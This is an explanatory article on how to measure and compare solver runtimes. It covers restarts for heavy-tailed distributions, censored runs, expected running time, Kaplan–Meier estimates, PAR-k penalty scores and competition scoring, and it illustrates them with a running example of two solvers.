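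Restarting after c seconds lowers the expected time if and only if a run that has lasted c seconds needs longer, on average, to finish than a fresh run. For a long-tailed runtime, the chance of finishing in the next second falls towards zero as the run goes on, so the average remaining time eventually exceeds the average time of a fresh run. Lorenz and Wörz prove that every long-tailed runtime that meets mild technical conditions has a cutoff that lowers the expected time.

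The gain can be large. Gomes and colleagues ran Satz on the logistics problem with different cutoffs and measured the number of backtracks per solution, including those in failed tries:

| Cutoff, in backtracks | Share of tries that succeed | Mean backtracks per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
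| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With a cutoff of 16 backtracks, more than 99% of tries fail, but this cutoff still outperforms one of 128,000 by a factor of 165. The formula gives 16/0.009, or about 1,800 backtracks. The mean runtime was 95 seconds, against 108 minutes for the original deterministic solver. On the blocks-world problem, which had no heavy tail, randomising and restarting only reduced the time from 30 minutes to 23.

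### Choosing the cutoff

Solver A from the running example finished seven of its ten runs, in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 seconds. With a cutoff of 10 seconds, the seven finished runs take 31 seconds in total and the other three take 10 seconds each, which makes 61 seconds. Seven of the ten tries succeed, so the expected time with restarts is 61/7, or about 8.7 seconds. Solver B finished all its runs in a mean of 47.5 seconds, and no cutoff below its longest run would improve on that. With restarts after 10 seconds, A is more than five times as fast as B. With the experiment's cutoff of 100 seconds, the formula would give 331/7, or 47.3 seconds, for A, almost the same as B.

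The figure of 8.7 seconds is too favourable to A, because the cutoff of 10 was chosen after looking at the runs. Nobody could have known beforehand that each run of A would either finish within 8 seconds or take more than 100. Searching these ten runs for the best cutoff makes the bias worse, since a cutoff of 6 seconds gives 47/6, or 7.8 seconds. The lowest estimate found this way is partly luck, and the same cutoff will tend to do worse on new runs. The ranking is safe here, though. Even if A's true chance of finishing within 10 seconds were only 50%, with the successful tries as quick as before, its expected time would be about 14 seconds, still far below B's.

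Larger experiments have the same problem. On a schedule for 16 sports teams, Gomes and colleagues found the lowest mean number of backtracks, 0.7 million, at a cutoff of 50,000. The mean was 1.6 million at a cutoff of 100,000 and 1.2 million at 250,000. The measured success rate was 7% at 50,000 and 6% at 100,000, although a longer try can't be less likely to succeed. Chance therefore accounts for part of the difference between the means, and the best cutoff may not be 50,000.

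A fair comparison uses one set of runs to choose the cutoff and another, with new seeds, to measure the restarted solver. If the cutoff is meant for a class of problems, the second set should also contain new instances. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives algorithms that pick a single restart schedule for a set of instances, and bounds on how well a schedule learned from training data will work on new ones.

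A cutoff can also work well without tuning. Železný, Srinivasan and Page, in *Lattice-Search Runtime Distributions May Be Heavy-Tailed*, studied a program that learns logical rules from examples, such as rules that predict which chemicals cause mutations. Of about 35,000 searches from random starting points, almost 20% found an acceptable rule within 0.1 seconds and almost 30% found none within 20 seconds. The researchers deliberately ignored these measurements and set the cutoff to 1 second. The time to learn a complete set of rules fell from 1,589 seconds to 9, and predictive accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.7%. The slower time came from a standard deterministic search that starts from the most general rule, so some of the gain may come from the random starting points and not from the restarts.

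### A schedule for unknown distributions

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal speedup of Las Vegas algorithms*, proved that when a solver's runtime distribution is known, using the same cutoff for every try minimises its expected runtime. The best cutoff c minimises E[min(T, c)]/F(c), where T is the runtime without restarts and F(c) is the probability that a try finishes within c. Because the tries are independent, the solver faces the same situation after a failed try as at the start, so the cutoff that was best for the first try is also best for the next.

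For an unknown distribution they proposed a universal schedule, with tries of

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

time units. Whenever the solver has completed two tries of one length, it makes a try of twice that length. If the best fixed cutoff gives an expected time of ℓ, the universal schedule needs at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, whatever the distribution. As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts, they also proved that this bound is tight in the worst case, so no other universal schedule can remove the logarithm.

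The constant matters in practice. If the ten measured runtimes were solver A's true distribution, the universal schedule with a unit of 1 second would take about 18 seconds on average, against 7.8 for the best fixed cutoff. That is a modest slowdown for a schedule that requires no knowledge of A. But the same schedule would slow B from 47.5 seconds to about 380, because B never finishes in under 20 seconds and the schedule spends 160 seconds on shorter tries before its first 32-second one. Gomes and colleagues found that the schedule often converges too slowly in practice. They note that its guarantee assumes no prior knowledge and unlimited time, and that a user with a deadline or some experience of similar problems can do better with other strategies.

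A later result can be used to estimate how much restarts could help, without first choosing a restart cutoff. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites a lemma by Scaman (2023) for runtimes T of at least one unit. The lemma shows that the best restart strategy takes, on average, at least h and at most e²(1 + ln h) · h, where h = 1/E[1/T] is the harmonic mean of the runtime. Very long runs add almost nothing to the average of 1/T, so their exact lengths barely affect h, though they can greatly change the ordinary mean. For A, h is about 5.2 seconds whether the three unfinished runs would have ended just after the cutoff or never. The upper limit is about 100 seconds, which is too loose to rank A against B.

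### When the mean is the right measure

Gomes and colleagues report that the erratic behaviour of the mean led researchers on hard search problems to use the median instead. The median is stable, but it does not reflect the tail that made the mean erratic. Solver A has a median of 5.5 seconds. If it never restarts, about 300 of every 1,000 jobs would take longer than 100 seconds each. Running 1,000 jobs one after another would therefore take at least 33,000 seconds, six times the 5,500 seconds estimated from the median.

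The expected total runtime of n jobs is n times the mean runtime, whatever the shape of the distribution and whether or not the jobs are independent. No other commonly used statistic has this property. For a user who cares about total runtime, rare long runs should therefore count at their full length.

This argument holds only if the mean is finite and the user waits for every run to finish. If the mean is infinite, the average cost per job keeps rising as jobs accumulate, and no budget based on past jobs is safe. If the user abandons some runs, they get fewer answers for the money, and averaging only the finished runs would make the solver with the most abandoned runs look cheapest. A comparison that includes abandoned runs therefore needs either a way to estimate the mean from incomplete data or a rule for assigning those runs a runtime, such as the one the SAT Competition uses.

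If the runtime distribution is close to exponential, as it often is for well-tuned local search, the mean causes few problems. For an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, so 100 runs give a standard error of 10% of the mean. The median is 69% of the mean, so the mean and median rank solvers in the same order.

If the tail is heavy, the user can still budget time with a mean, but it should be the mean runtime with restarts, since anyone who knows about the tail would use them. That mean is finite, and an experimenter can measure it on fresh seeds, with the cutoff fixed in advance and stated in the report. In the running example, 1,000 jobs would take A about 2.4 hours with restarts and B about 13 hours, subject to the warning about how the cutoff was chosen.

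## Runs stopped before they finish

A *censored* run is one that the experimenter stopped at the cutoff c, so we know only that its runtime T is longer than c. Solver A has three such runs, all stopped at 100 seconds. Each might have finished after 101 seconds, after a week or never. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

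Readers can misread a run stopped at a cutoff by treating it as missing, as if it might have taken 4 seconds like most of the others, or by taking the cutoff as its runtime. *COCO: A Platform for Comparing Continuous Optimizers in a Black-Box Setting* (2016), by Hansen, Auger and colleagues, treats the runtime of an unsuccessful run as undefined but bounded from below by the work done in it.

Splitting the mean at the cutoff shows how much this leaves open:

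E(T) = E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) · E[T − c | T > c].

The measured runs give an estimate of the first term and of P(T > c), the probability of not finishing. They give no estimate of the last factor, r, the average time that the unfinished runs still needed. A's mean is 33.1 + 0.3r seconds, while B finished every run with a mean of 47.5 seconds. A therefore has the lower mean only if r is below 48 seconds, and no calculation on these ten runs can determine whether it is.

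Li (2026), in *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, measured how many training updates a neural network takes to leave a region around its starting point, stopping each run after 1,000 updates. A full mean would have required an upper limit on the expected remaining time of every run still inside the region. For one type of network, even 128 further runs did not provide that limit, so Li reported only averages up to the cutoff.

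### Three averages of the same runs

Reports usually handle A's unfinished runs in one of three ways:

| Treatment | A, in seconds | B, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the unfinished runs | 31/7 = 4.4 | 47.5 |
| Count each unfinished run as 100 seconds | 331/10 = 33.1 | 47.5 |
| Divide the total time by the number of finished runs | 331/7 = 47.3 | 47.5 |

A is almost eleven times as fast as B in the top row, and the two are practically equal in the bottom one.

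Dropping the unfinished runs gives the average time of the runs that finish within 100 seconds. Nobody can choose to have only such runs, so this average doesn't help in choosing between the solvers. It can also improve when a solver gets worse. If A crashed after 3 seconds in every run that had not finished by then, only its runs of 2, 3 and 3 seconds would remain, and its average would fall from 4.4 to 2.7 seconds.

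The practice is common elsewhere too. Researchers who build detectors for sudden changes in a data stream want to know how long a detector runs, on average, before it raises a false alarm. Many recordings end before any alarm, and a conventional estimate leaves them out. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, prove that leaving them out makes the estimate too low, by at least as much as an average that treats the end of each cut-off recording as an alarm.

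Averaging the runtimes with each unfinished run counted as the cutoff time c gives the *restricted mean*, an estimate of E[min(T, c)]. Someone who starts A and gives up after 100 seconds will wait 33.1 seconds on average, against 47.5 for B. This correctly describes the waiting time but leaves out that three of A's ten runs ended without a solution, so a report should always give the share of finished runs next to it. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, object that ranking solvers by the restricted mean amounts to placing no value on solving the problem. Under this measure, a run that finds the answer after 99.9 seconds counts almost the same as one that fails at 100.

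Reporting the restricted mean as the mean runtime is an error, and it matters for programs that learn from past runs which solver to use on which instance. According to *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021), counting timeouts as if they had finished at the cutoff systematically underestimates the true runtime, and so does ignoring them. The mistake most favours the solvers that time out most often. *Run2Survive* (2020) instead treats timeouts as censored runs, estimates a runtime distribution for each solver on each instance, and gives high priority to avoiding timeouts when it picks a solver.

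The bottom row gives the *expected running time* (ERT), which is the total time spent in all runs, finished or not, divided by the number of finished runs. It is the sample version of the restart formula E[min(T, c)]/F(c), with 33.1 seconds for the numerator and 0.7 for the denominator. It estimates how long A takes on average to finish if the user restarts it every 100 seconds. The failed runs take 42.9 of the 47.3 seconds, and the successful run takes the other 4.4.

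Hoos and Stützle describe the same formula as the well-established way to estimate an algorithm's mean runtime. That description is misleading for A, because A's mean runtime without restarts could be 34 seconds or infinite, and the ERT would be 47.3 seconds in either case.

### ERT as the mean of an exponential

There is one kind of runtime for which the ERT does estimate the ordinary mean. Suppose the runtime is exponential with mean θ. A run that finishes at time t then has probability density (1/θ) · e^(−t/θ), and a run that is still going at the cutoff has probability e^(−c/θ). For k finished runs and a total time S over all runs, multiplying these gives

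L(θ) = θ^(−k) · e^(−S/θ).

The best-fitting θ is the one that makes the observed data most probable. Setting the derivative of ln L(θ) to zero gives −k/θ + S/θ² = 0, so θ = S/k, which is the ERT.

The two readings agree because an exponentially distributed runtime is memoryless, so restarts don't change its mean. An experimenter with good evidence that runtimes are exponentially distributed, as with well-tuned local search, can therefore stop runs early and still estimate the mean.

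A's runtimes are far from exponentially distributed. If they were exponential with a mean of 47.3 seconds, each run would have a 16% chance of finishing within 8 seconds, and the chance that seven or more of ten would do so, as A's did, would be less than one in 5,000. About seven of the ten runs would also be expected to finish between 8 and 100 seconds, but none did. Anyone who used the fitted curve to plan for a 10-second deadline would expect A to meet it about a fifth of the time instead of 70%.

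### How the cutoff changes the ERT

Since A and B are not exponential, their ERTs change with the cutoff. The same ten runs of each solver, cut off at different times, give the following figures in seconds:

| Cutoff | Restricted mean, A | Restricted mean, B | ERT, A | ERT, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 | no finished run |
| 30 | 12.1 | 28.5 | 17.3 | 95.0 |
| 60 | 21.1 | 42.5 | 30.1 | 53.1 |
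| 100 | 33.1 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 303.1 | 47.5 | 433.0 | 47.5 |

The last row assumes that A's three unfinished runs would still be going after 1,000 seconds. A's ERT is less than a fifth of B's at a cutoff of 30 seconds, about equal to it at 100 and nine times as long at 1,000. A and B nearly tie at 100 seconds only because the experimenter happened to choose that cutoff.

The ERTs move in opposite directions because early restarts help A and hurt B. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it is a mistake to quote an ERT without its cutoff or to compare ERTs with different cutoffs.

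SP1, the average time of the successful runs divided by the share of runs that succeed, is meant to depend less on the cutoff. For A it is 4.4/0.7, or 6.3 seconds, at every cutoff from 8 seconds upwards. This is too low, because it counts a failed try as taking the same 4.4 seconds as a successful one. Even the best restart cutoff gives 7.8 seconds on A's ten runs. For B, SP1 still depends on the cutoff, rising from 47.5 seconds at a cutoff of 100 seconds to 83 at a cutoff of 30. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) concludes that the maximum budget influences any performance measure, including SP1.

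### ERT in the COCO platform

ERT is a standard measure for black-box optimisers, programs that look for the lowest value of a function they can only evaluate at chosen points. The COCO platform runs these programs on a fixed collection of test functions and measures runtime in function evaluations. A run succeeds when its best value so far comes within a chosen distance of the true minimum. *COCO: Performance Assessment* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) traces ERT to a 1997 paper by Price and calls it the average runtime.

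COCO also produces a distribution of runtimes with restarts. It picks recorded runs at random, with replacement, until it picks a successful one, and adds up the evaluations of all the runs it picked. Repeating this a hundred or a thousand times gives a sample of simulated runtimes whose average approaches the ERT. For A, almost none of the simulated runtimes would be near the ERT of 47.3 seconds, because 70% would be between 2 and 8 seconds, another 21% between 102 and 108, and the rest above 200.

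COCO's tables show the ERT followed by a number in brackets, which is half the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of these simulated runtimes. For A it would be about 53 seconds. This number describes how much restarted runs vary, so it would not shrink if the experimenter made more runs, but readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error.

To estimate the margin of error, one can draw ten runs from A's ten, with repeats allowed, recompute the ERT, and do this many times. In about 92% of the draws, five to nine of the ten runs will be finished ones, and A's ERT will range from roughly 15 to 105 seconds. With the same procedure, B's ERT ranges from about 34 to 61 seconds. Ten runs are far too few to determine A's ERT, because it depends strongly on the number of failures.

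The meaning of the ERT also depends on who chose the stopping point. Many optimisers stop by themselves when they no longer make progress, and a user would then restart them, so the ERT reflects how the program really behaves. Hansen and colleagues note that the ERT's dependence on the stopping rule is a disadvantage if the rule is considered a trivial detail, and an advantage if it is considered part of the algorithm. But if the experimenter imposes a budget only to keep the test short, simulated restarts may not reflect the program's real performance. Hansen and colleagues warn that the result is likely to be too pessimistic near or beyond the budget if fewer than half the runs succeed. With a 30-second budget, for example, B succeeds in three of ten runs and has an ERT of 95 seconds, twice its true average of 47.5 seconds on these runs.

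Imposed budgets are still common. *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses a relative version of ERT with 15 runs per solver and stops every run after 2,000 evaluations per dimension, or 20,000 for a function of ten variables. An optimiser that typically needs 30,000 evaluations on such a function would look much worse than it is.

Another objection is that runs on different instances may not count as repetitions. COCO's 15 runs on a function are usually on 15 different instances, versions of the function with the minimum moved or the axes rotated. Hansen and colleagues treat these as repetitions, assuming that the runtime distribution is the same on all of them. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls this "very questionable" and recommends at least five to ten runs on each instance, with a separate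 ERT for each. If an optimiser always succeeds after 100 evaluations on 14 instances and always fails after 10,000 on the last, its pooled ERT is 11,400/14, or about 814 evaluations. No user would see that figure, because every run on the first 14 instances takes 100 evaluations and restarting on the last never succeeds.

If no run reaches the target, the ERT has a zero denominator. COCO's simulated restarts would never stop, so Hansen and colleagues leave the runtime undefined, and COCO's tables print an infinity sign. *Benchmarking the Hooke-Jeeves Method, MTS-LS1, and BSrr* (2022) contains many such entries for functions of 80 variables. Beside the infinity sign, the tables give "0/15" for the successes and the median number of evaluations that the runs used, in one case three million. Without that median, a reader could not distinguish an optimiser that failed after three million evaluations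 from one that was stopped after a hundred.

*Where's Ben Nevis?* (2024) tests optimisers on a height map of Great Britain with 957,174 local optima, where the task is to find the highest mountain. Some optimisers almost never find it, so their ERT is infinite or depends on one or two lucky runs. The paper proposes a generalised ERT, which estimates the number of evaluations needed to win one score point, rather than to reach one success. This gives a finite number for more optimisers, but the ranking then depends on how the points are awarded. Other researchers have filled in missing relative ERTs with PAR10, a penalty score that counts an unfinished run as ten times the cutoff.

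### Runs with different cutoffs

Some experiments give each run its own cutoff. When Krüger and colleagues first tested the solver Glucose on formulas with extra learned clauses, it took more than ten days on some of them, although it had taken at most 95 minutes on the original formulas. They then set each run's cutoff at 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time that averaged 12 hours. A few runs could therefore go on for days and provide data on very long runtimes, in a fraction of the computing time needed to let all of them do so.

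Counting the finished runs is no longer enough for such data. Suppose the experimenter randomly picks three of B's ten runs and sends them to a shared machine, where the cutoff is 32 seconds. One finishes after 25 seconds. The other two would have taken 40 and 75 seconds, but are stopped at 32. Six of the ten runs finished within 50 seconds, but the experimenter can't know whether one or both of the stopped runs would have done so too. Leaving these two out gives 6/8, or 75%, which is again an average over a selected group.

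The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* uses each run for as long as it lasted. It estimates S(t), the probability that a run takes longer than t, as a product with one factor for each time at which a run finished:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all finishing times tᵢ ≤ t.

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that finished at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still going just before. Each factor is the estimated chance that a run which has lasted until tᵢ also gets past it. For B's ten runs, the calculation is as follows:

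| Time tᵢ | Still going, nᵢ | Finished, dᵢ | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 35 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.56 |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.14 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two runs were stopped at 32 seconds, so the number still going falls from seven at 30 seconds to five at 35. The two stopped runs count as lasting past 20, 25 and 30 seconds, but they are left out of the calculation after that. Each of the five remaining runs then lowers the curve by 0.14 instead of 0.10 when it finishes, because the stopped runs' share is split equally among them.

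The estimated chance of finishing within 50 seconds is 72%, against 70% in the full data. The mean is the area under S(t), which here is 47.4 seconds, against a true mean of 47.5. Dropping the two stopped runs would give 45.0 seconds, and counting them as 32 seconds each would give 42.4. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is this close partly by luck, because one of the stopped runs was fairly short and the other fairly long.

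With one common cutoff, the method adds nothing. No run leaves before the cutoff except by finishing, so the number still going after each step is the number just before the next, and these cancel in the product. For A, it is

9/10 · 7/9 · 6/7 · 5/6 · 4/5 · 3/4 = 3/10,

which is simply the share of runs that did not finish. In general, if k of n runs have finished by time t, the product is (n − k)/n, and the Kaplan–Meier curve is the ordinary measured curve turned upside down. A report that applies it to runs with a single cutoff is not wrong, but it has not corrected anything.

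The method also cannot show anything beyond the longest run. In simulations by Miyagawa and Ebihara, recordings lasted at most 300 time steps. When the true average time to a false alarm was longer than that, every estimator they tried underestimated it. They point out that no estimate can be unbiased in this case without further assumptions, such as a particular shape for the unseen part of the curve. The curve also depends on very few runs near the end of the observed range. In the example, the last step from 0.14 to 0 comes from a single run of 95 seconds.

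### When the reason for stopping matters

Kaplan–Meier estimates assume that the runs stopped at a given time would have gone on like the runs that continued. This holds if the experimenter sets the cutoffs in advance or draws them at random, as Krüger and colleagues did. Miyagawa and Ebihara argue that it also holds for a detector that sees only the data so far, because, unlike a detector that reads the whole recording first, it can't react to when the recording will end. Some solvers have a similar problem because they receive their time limit as an input and plan their search around it. Their runs with a 32-second limit and their runs with a 100-second limit come from different distributions, so a single curve can't describe both.

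Stopping runs that look hopeless breaks the assumption. Suppose the experimenter watches B's progress and, after 32 seconds, stops the three runs furthest from a solution, which would have taken 60, 75 and 95 seconds. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that they would have resembled the four runs that continued, which took 35, 40, 45 and 50 seconds. It therefore estimates that every run finishes within 50 seconds and that the mean is 37.3 seconds, when the true mean is 47.5.

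The ERT works better here. The ten runs took 341 seconds in total and seven of them finished, which gives 48.7 seconds per answer. This is a fair estimate of how long B takes if the user stops unpromising runs after 32 seconds and restarts them. But it is only useful if a program can apply the same rule again. If the experimenter judged by eye which runs to stop, nobody else can reproduce the procedure, and later users will get different results.

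Crashes also need to be distinguished by cause. A run interrupted by a power cut is an ordinary censored run, because the power cut is unrelated to the solver's progress. The experimenter can also recover the missing runtime by repeating the run with the same seed, as long as the solver's search does not depend on timing. A run that exhausts the memory, however, would crash again on the same machine. Suppose five of ten runs exhaust the memory after 1 second and the other five finish after 50. If the analyst marks the crashes as censored, the Kaplan–Meier curve shows every run finishing by 50 seconds, although half of them never finish. For a user with the same amount of memory, the crashed runs should count as unfinished at every later time and stay in the denominator of the fraction finished.

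Leaving out whole instances can hide the same problem. Krüger and colleagues began with 61 formulas and excluded eight, five of them because Glucose ran out of memory on some of the versions with extra clauses. They said these cases could skew the analysis, since nobody knows how Glucose would have performed with enough memory. Excluding them was reasonable and openly reported, but the results describe only formulas on which memory was not a limit.

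When nobody knows why runs stopped, an analyst can still calculate limits that hold whatever the reason. In the example with the three killed runs, seven of B's ten runs finished within 50 seconds. The share finishing by then would be 70% if none of the killed runs would have finished in time, and 100% if all of them would have. The true share is 70%, but Kaplan–Meier gives 100%. According to Miyagawa and Ebihara, a study by Malmquist (2025) found that even 90% censoring can be tolerable with 30 to 150 subjects if the censoring times are spread evenly. They add that the error grows sharply if censoring tends to happen just before the event, as it would if an impatient experimenter stopped runs that were about to finish.

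### When no run finishes

With a cutoff of 10 seconds, all ten runs of B are censored. No finished runs are left to average, the ERT is undefined and the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 1. Only the restricted mean can still be calculated. It is 10 seconds with a standard deviation of zero, which makes it look like the most precise result in the experiment, although it shows only that no run finished within the cutoff.

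If B had a 26% chance of finishing within 10 seconds, the probability of ten failures in a row would be only about 5%. A higher chance is therefore unlikely, so restarting B every 10 seconds would probably take at least 28 seconds per answer, against 8.7 for A. This is good evidence that A is better for a user who restarts every 10 seconds, but it doesn't establish B's mean without restarts, which could be 11 seconds or a year.

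Graham and colleagues use a more extreme example. One algorithm solves 99 of 100 problems in a second each and runs for ten days on the last without solving it. Another runs for ten days on each of the 100 problems and solves none. Almost everyone would choose the first algorithm, yet its mean runtime could be higher. If its last problem needed 100 years, its mean would be about a year, while the second algorithm might have been about to finish every run, with a mean of little more than ten days. The choice between them is based on the probability of solving a problem within the ten-day cutoff.

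If both competitors finish no runs, even that comparison is uninformative, and the experimenter has to use a longer cutoff or easier instances. Optimisers can also be compared on easier targets, because a run that misses the final target has usually reached some of them. COCO records a runtime for each of many targets in every run. Its significance test also ranks failed runs by the best value they reached, compared at an equal number of evaluations, as *Parallel black-box optimization of expensive high-dimensional multimodal functions via magnitude* (2022) describes. For satisfiability solvers, by contrast, an assignment that leaves one clause unsatisfied is not a solution, and may be no closer to one than an assignment that leaves ten.

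A few successes are weak evidence that one optimiser is better than another that had none. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from 0 in 15 at the 5% level. If two equally good optimisers have four successes between them in 15 runs each, all four will belong to the same optimiser about 10% of the time. A results table would then show a finite ERT for one and an infinite ERT for the other.

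## Penalty scores and the value of time

A *penalised average runtime*, or PAR-k, counts every unfinished run as k times the cutoff c and then takes the ordinary average:

PAR-k = (total time of the finished runs + k · c · number of unfinished runs) / number of runs.

PAR-k is the mean runtime when each failed run counts as k times the cutoff. With k = 1 it is the restricted mean, and a larger k penalises failures more heavily. The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, so with the main track's cutoff of 5,000 seconds, each unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds. PAR-10 is standard in algorithm selection, where a program picks a solver for each instance. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026), for example, uses a cutoff of 3,600 seconds and counts a run as 36,000 seconds if it times out, crashes or runs out of memory.

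### Two reversals

The ten runs of solvers A and B give these scores, in seconds:

| Cutoff | k | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 33.1 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 63.1 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 303.1 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 21.1 | 42.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 39.1 | 54.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 183.1 | 150.5 |

At a cutoff of 100 seconds, A's seven finished runs contribute 3.1 seconds to its average, and its three unfinished runs, each counted as k times the cutoff, contribute 30k. B's score is 47.5 for any k because it finished every run. The two scores are equal at k = 44.4/30, or about 1.48, and A has the lower score only when k is below that.

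At a cutoff of 60 seconds, two of B's runs are unfinished as well. A has the better PAR-2, and B wins only if k is above about 4.6. With k fixed at 2, the order changes at a cutoff of about 87 seconds. The solvers are the same in every row of the table, and an experimenter who had already seen the runs could pick a row to suit either one.

### Scores that fall as the cutoff rises

B's PAR-2 is 54.5 seconds at a cutoff of 60 seconds and 47.5 at a cutoff of 100, so B seems to get faster when it has more time. Graham and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of PAR, along with the arbitrary choice of k. The restricted mean can't fall as the cutoff rises.

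The reason is that a higher cutoff has two opposite effects. Suppose the experimenter raises the cutoff c by one second. Every run that is still going then costs k seconds more. But every run that finishes during that second now counts at its real length, about c, and no longer as k · c, which saves (k − 1) · c. If h is the chance that a run still going at time c finishes in the next second, the score falls whenever

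(k − 1) · c · h > k.

B's PAR-2 rises to 60.5 as the cutoff approaches 75 seconds, then drops to 53.0 at 75, when one more run finishes. For an exponential runtime with a mean of 100 seconds, h is 1/100, so PAR-2 rises to a peak of about 114 at a cutoff of 200 seconds, then falls towards 100. PAR-2 scores from experiments with different cutoffs are therefore not comparable, even for the same solver on the same instance.

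### What one more solved instance is worth

Choosing k means deciding how much speed can make up for a failure, and this has long been disputed in solver competitions. The organisers of the SAT Competition (2009) asked entrants to vote on a scoring scheme. As an example, the organisers asked which of two solvers is better if both solve the same 100 instances, one in 1,000 seconds and the other in 100, but the slower one also solves one more instance. They thought the answer was "probably not unique" and depended on the user.

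One option was to count solved instances and use total time only to break ties, so that speed could not make up for a failure. Another was a time penalty like PAR-k. A third added up the logarithms of the runtimes, so that cutting a runtime from 1,000 seconds to 100 counts about as much as cutting it from 100 to 10. The organisers tried the schemes on solvers from the 2007 competition. In one category, minisat solved 71 instances and a version of SATzilla solved 69. With plain times, minisat was ahead at all four penalty factors, from 10 to 10,000. With logarithms, SATzilla was ahead at 10, 100 and 1,000, and minisat was ahead only at 10,000.

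The SAT Competition has since settled on PAR-2. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024) explain that the competition uses it because it favours faster solvers and does not only count solved instances. In that year's Cloud track, PRS-distributed came second with 330 solved instances, ahead of Painless with 334.

A larger gap appeared in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), which tests solvers on problems with conditions on weighted sums of true-or-false variables. The competition ranked solvers by the number of instances solved until 2026, when it switched to PAR-2 with a one-hour cutoff. In the main optimisation track, a hybrid solver solved 354 of 585 instances, the second-highest number of any sequential solver, but finished sixth. AutoAdaptRoundingSat solved only 331 and finished fifth. It averaged about 200 seconds per solved instance, against about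 700 for the hybrid. The hybrid avoided 165,600 seconds of penalties by solving 23 more instances, but took about 183,000 seconds longer in total on the instances it solved. With any k above about 2.2, the hybrid would have ranked higher.

### Scores that depend on the competitors

Another problem with the purse, the scoring system that the SAT Competition wanted to replace in 2009, was that a third solver's results could change the order of two others. PAR-k avoids this because a solver's score depends only on its own runs, the instances, the cutoff and the hardware.

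Processing the scores afterwards can bring the problem back. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* rescales PAR-10 on each instance, so that the best solver gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If two solvers take 5 and 10 seconds, the slower one gets 0. If a third solver is added and times out, the same 10-second run gets 0.9999.

*On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) compares six programs that choose a solver for each instance, across 15 sets of problems, and shows how far two relative scores can disagree. The closed gap is the share of the PAR-10 difference between the best single solver and a perfect chooser that a program makes up. The MiniZinc Challenge score gives a program points for each competitor it beats on each instance. A program called ASAP came first by the closed gap and last by MiniZinc points, while a random forest did the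 reverse.

Both results reflect real differences between the programs. The random forest was faster on 11,983 instances and ASAP on 3,618, but ASAP solved more instances in total, and Amadini and colleagues think it fair to call ASAP the better program. Under the points system, the random forest stays ahead even if differences of up to 103 seconds count as ties. The closed-gap score can also mislead. On a set of travelling-salesman problems, the best single solver was already almost perfect, so there was hardly any gap to close. The random forest solved over 90% of those instances but scored −19, and it would need about 20 perfect scores elsewhere to make up for that.

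### From preferences to a utility function

Graham and colleagues derive the score from users' preferences. They expect most people to prefer an algorithm that solves 99 of 100 problems to one that solves none, even if a bug kept the long runs of both from ever ending and so made both mean runtimes infinite. They attribute this to users eventually giving up and doing something else. A delivery company, for example, has to send out its drivers at some point, with or without the best route. A run of a thousand years is therefore no worse for a user than a run of a trillion years.

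One proposal sets out six rules that reasonable preferences between algorithms should follow. Some of them involve lotteries, in which a random draw decides which algorithm runs.

1. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
2. If X is better than Y, a lottery between them gets better as the chance of drawing X rises.
3. If Y lies between X and Z in quality, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
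4. Replacing each possible runtime with a lottery that is exactly as good leaves the algorithm as good as before.
5. A runtime of exactly t is at least as good as any algorithm that always takes t or longer, and no better than any algorithm that never takes longer than t.
6. Certainly finishing before the cutoff is strictly better than certainly missing it.

The first four adapt the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The last two are new and specific to runtimes.

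The rules imply that a user ranks algorithms by the expected value of a utility function, which gives the value of an answer at each time. By rule 3, for a run that finishes at time t, before the cutoff, there is a probability p(t) that makes the user indifferent between the run and a lottery that gives an immediate answer with probability p(t) and no answer otherwise. For a run that misses the cutoff, p is 0. By rule 4, the user can replace each possible runtime of an algorithm with its lottery. This turns the algorithm into a single lottery with probability E[p(T)] of an immediate answer, where T is the runtime. By rule 2, the algorithm with the higher E[p(T)] is better, so p is the utility function.

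The function p starts at 1, never rises, stays above 0 until the cutoff and is 0 from then on. Any other utility function that gives the same preferences is a positive multiple of p plus a constant. The function p can have any shape within these limits, so the theorem does not determine which score to use.

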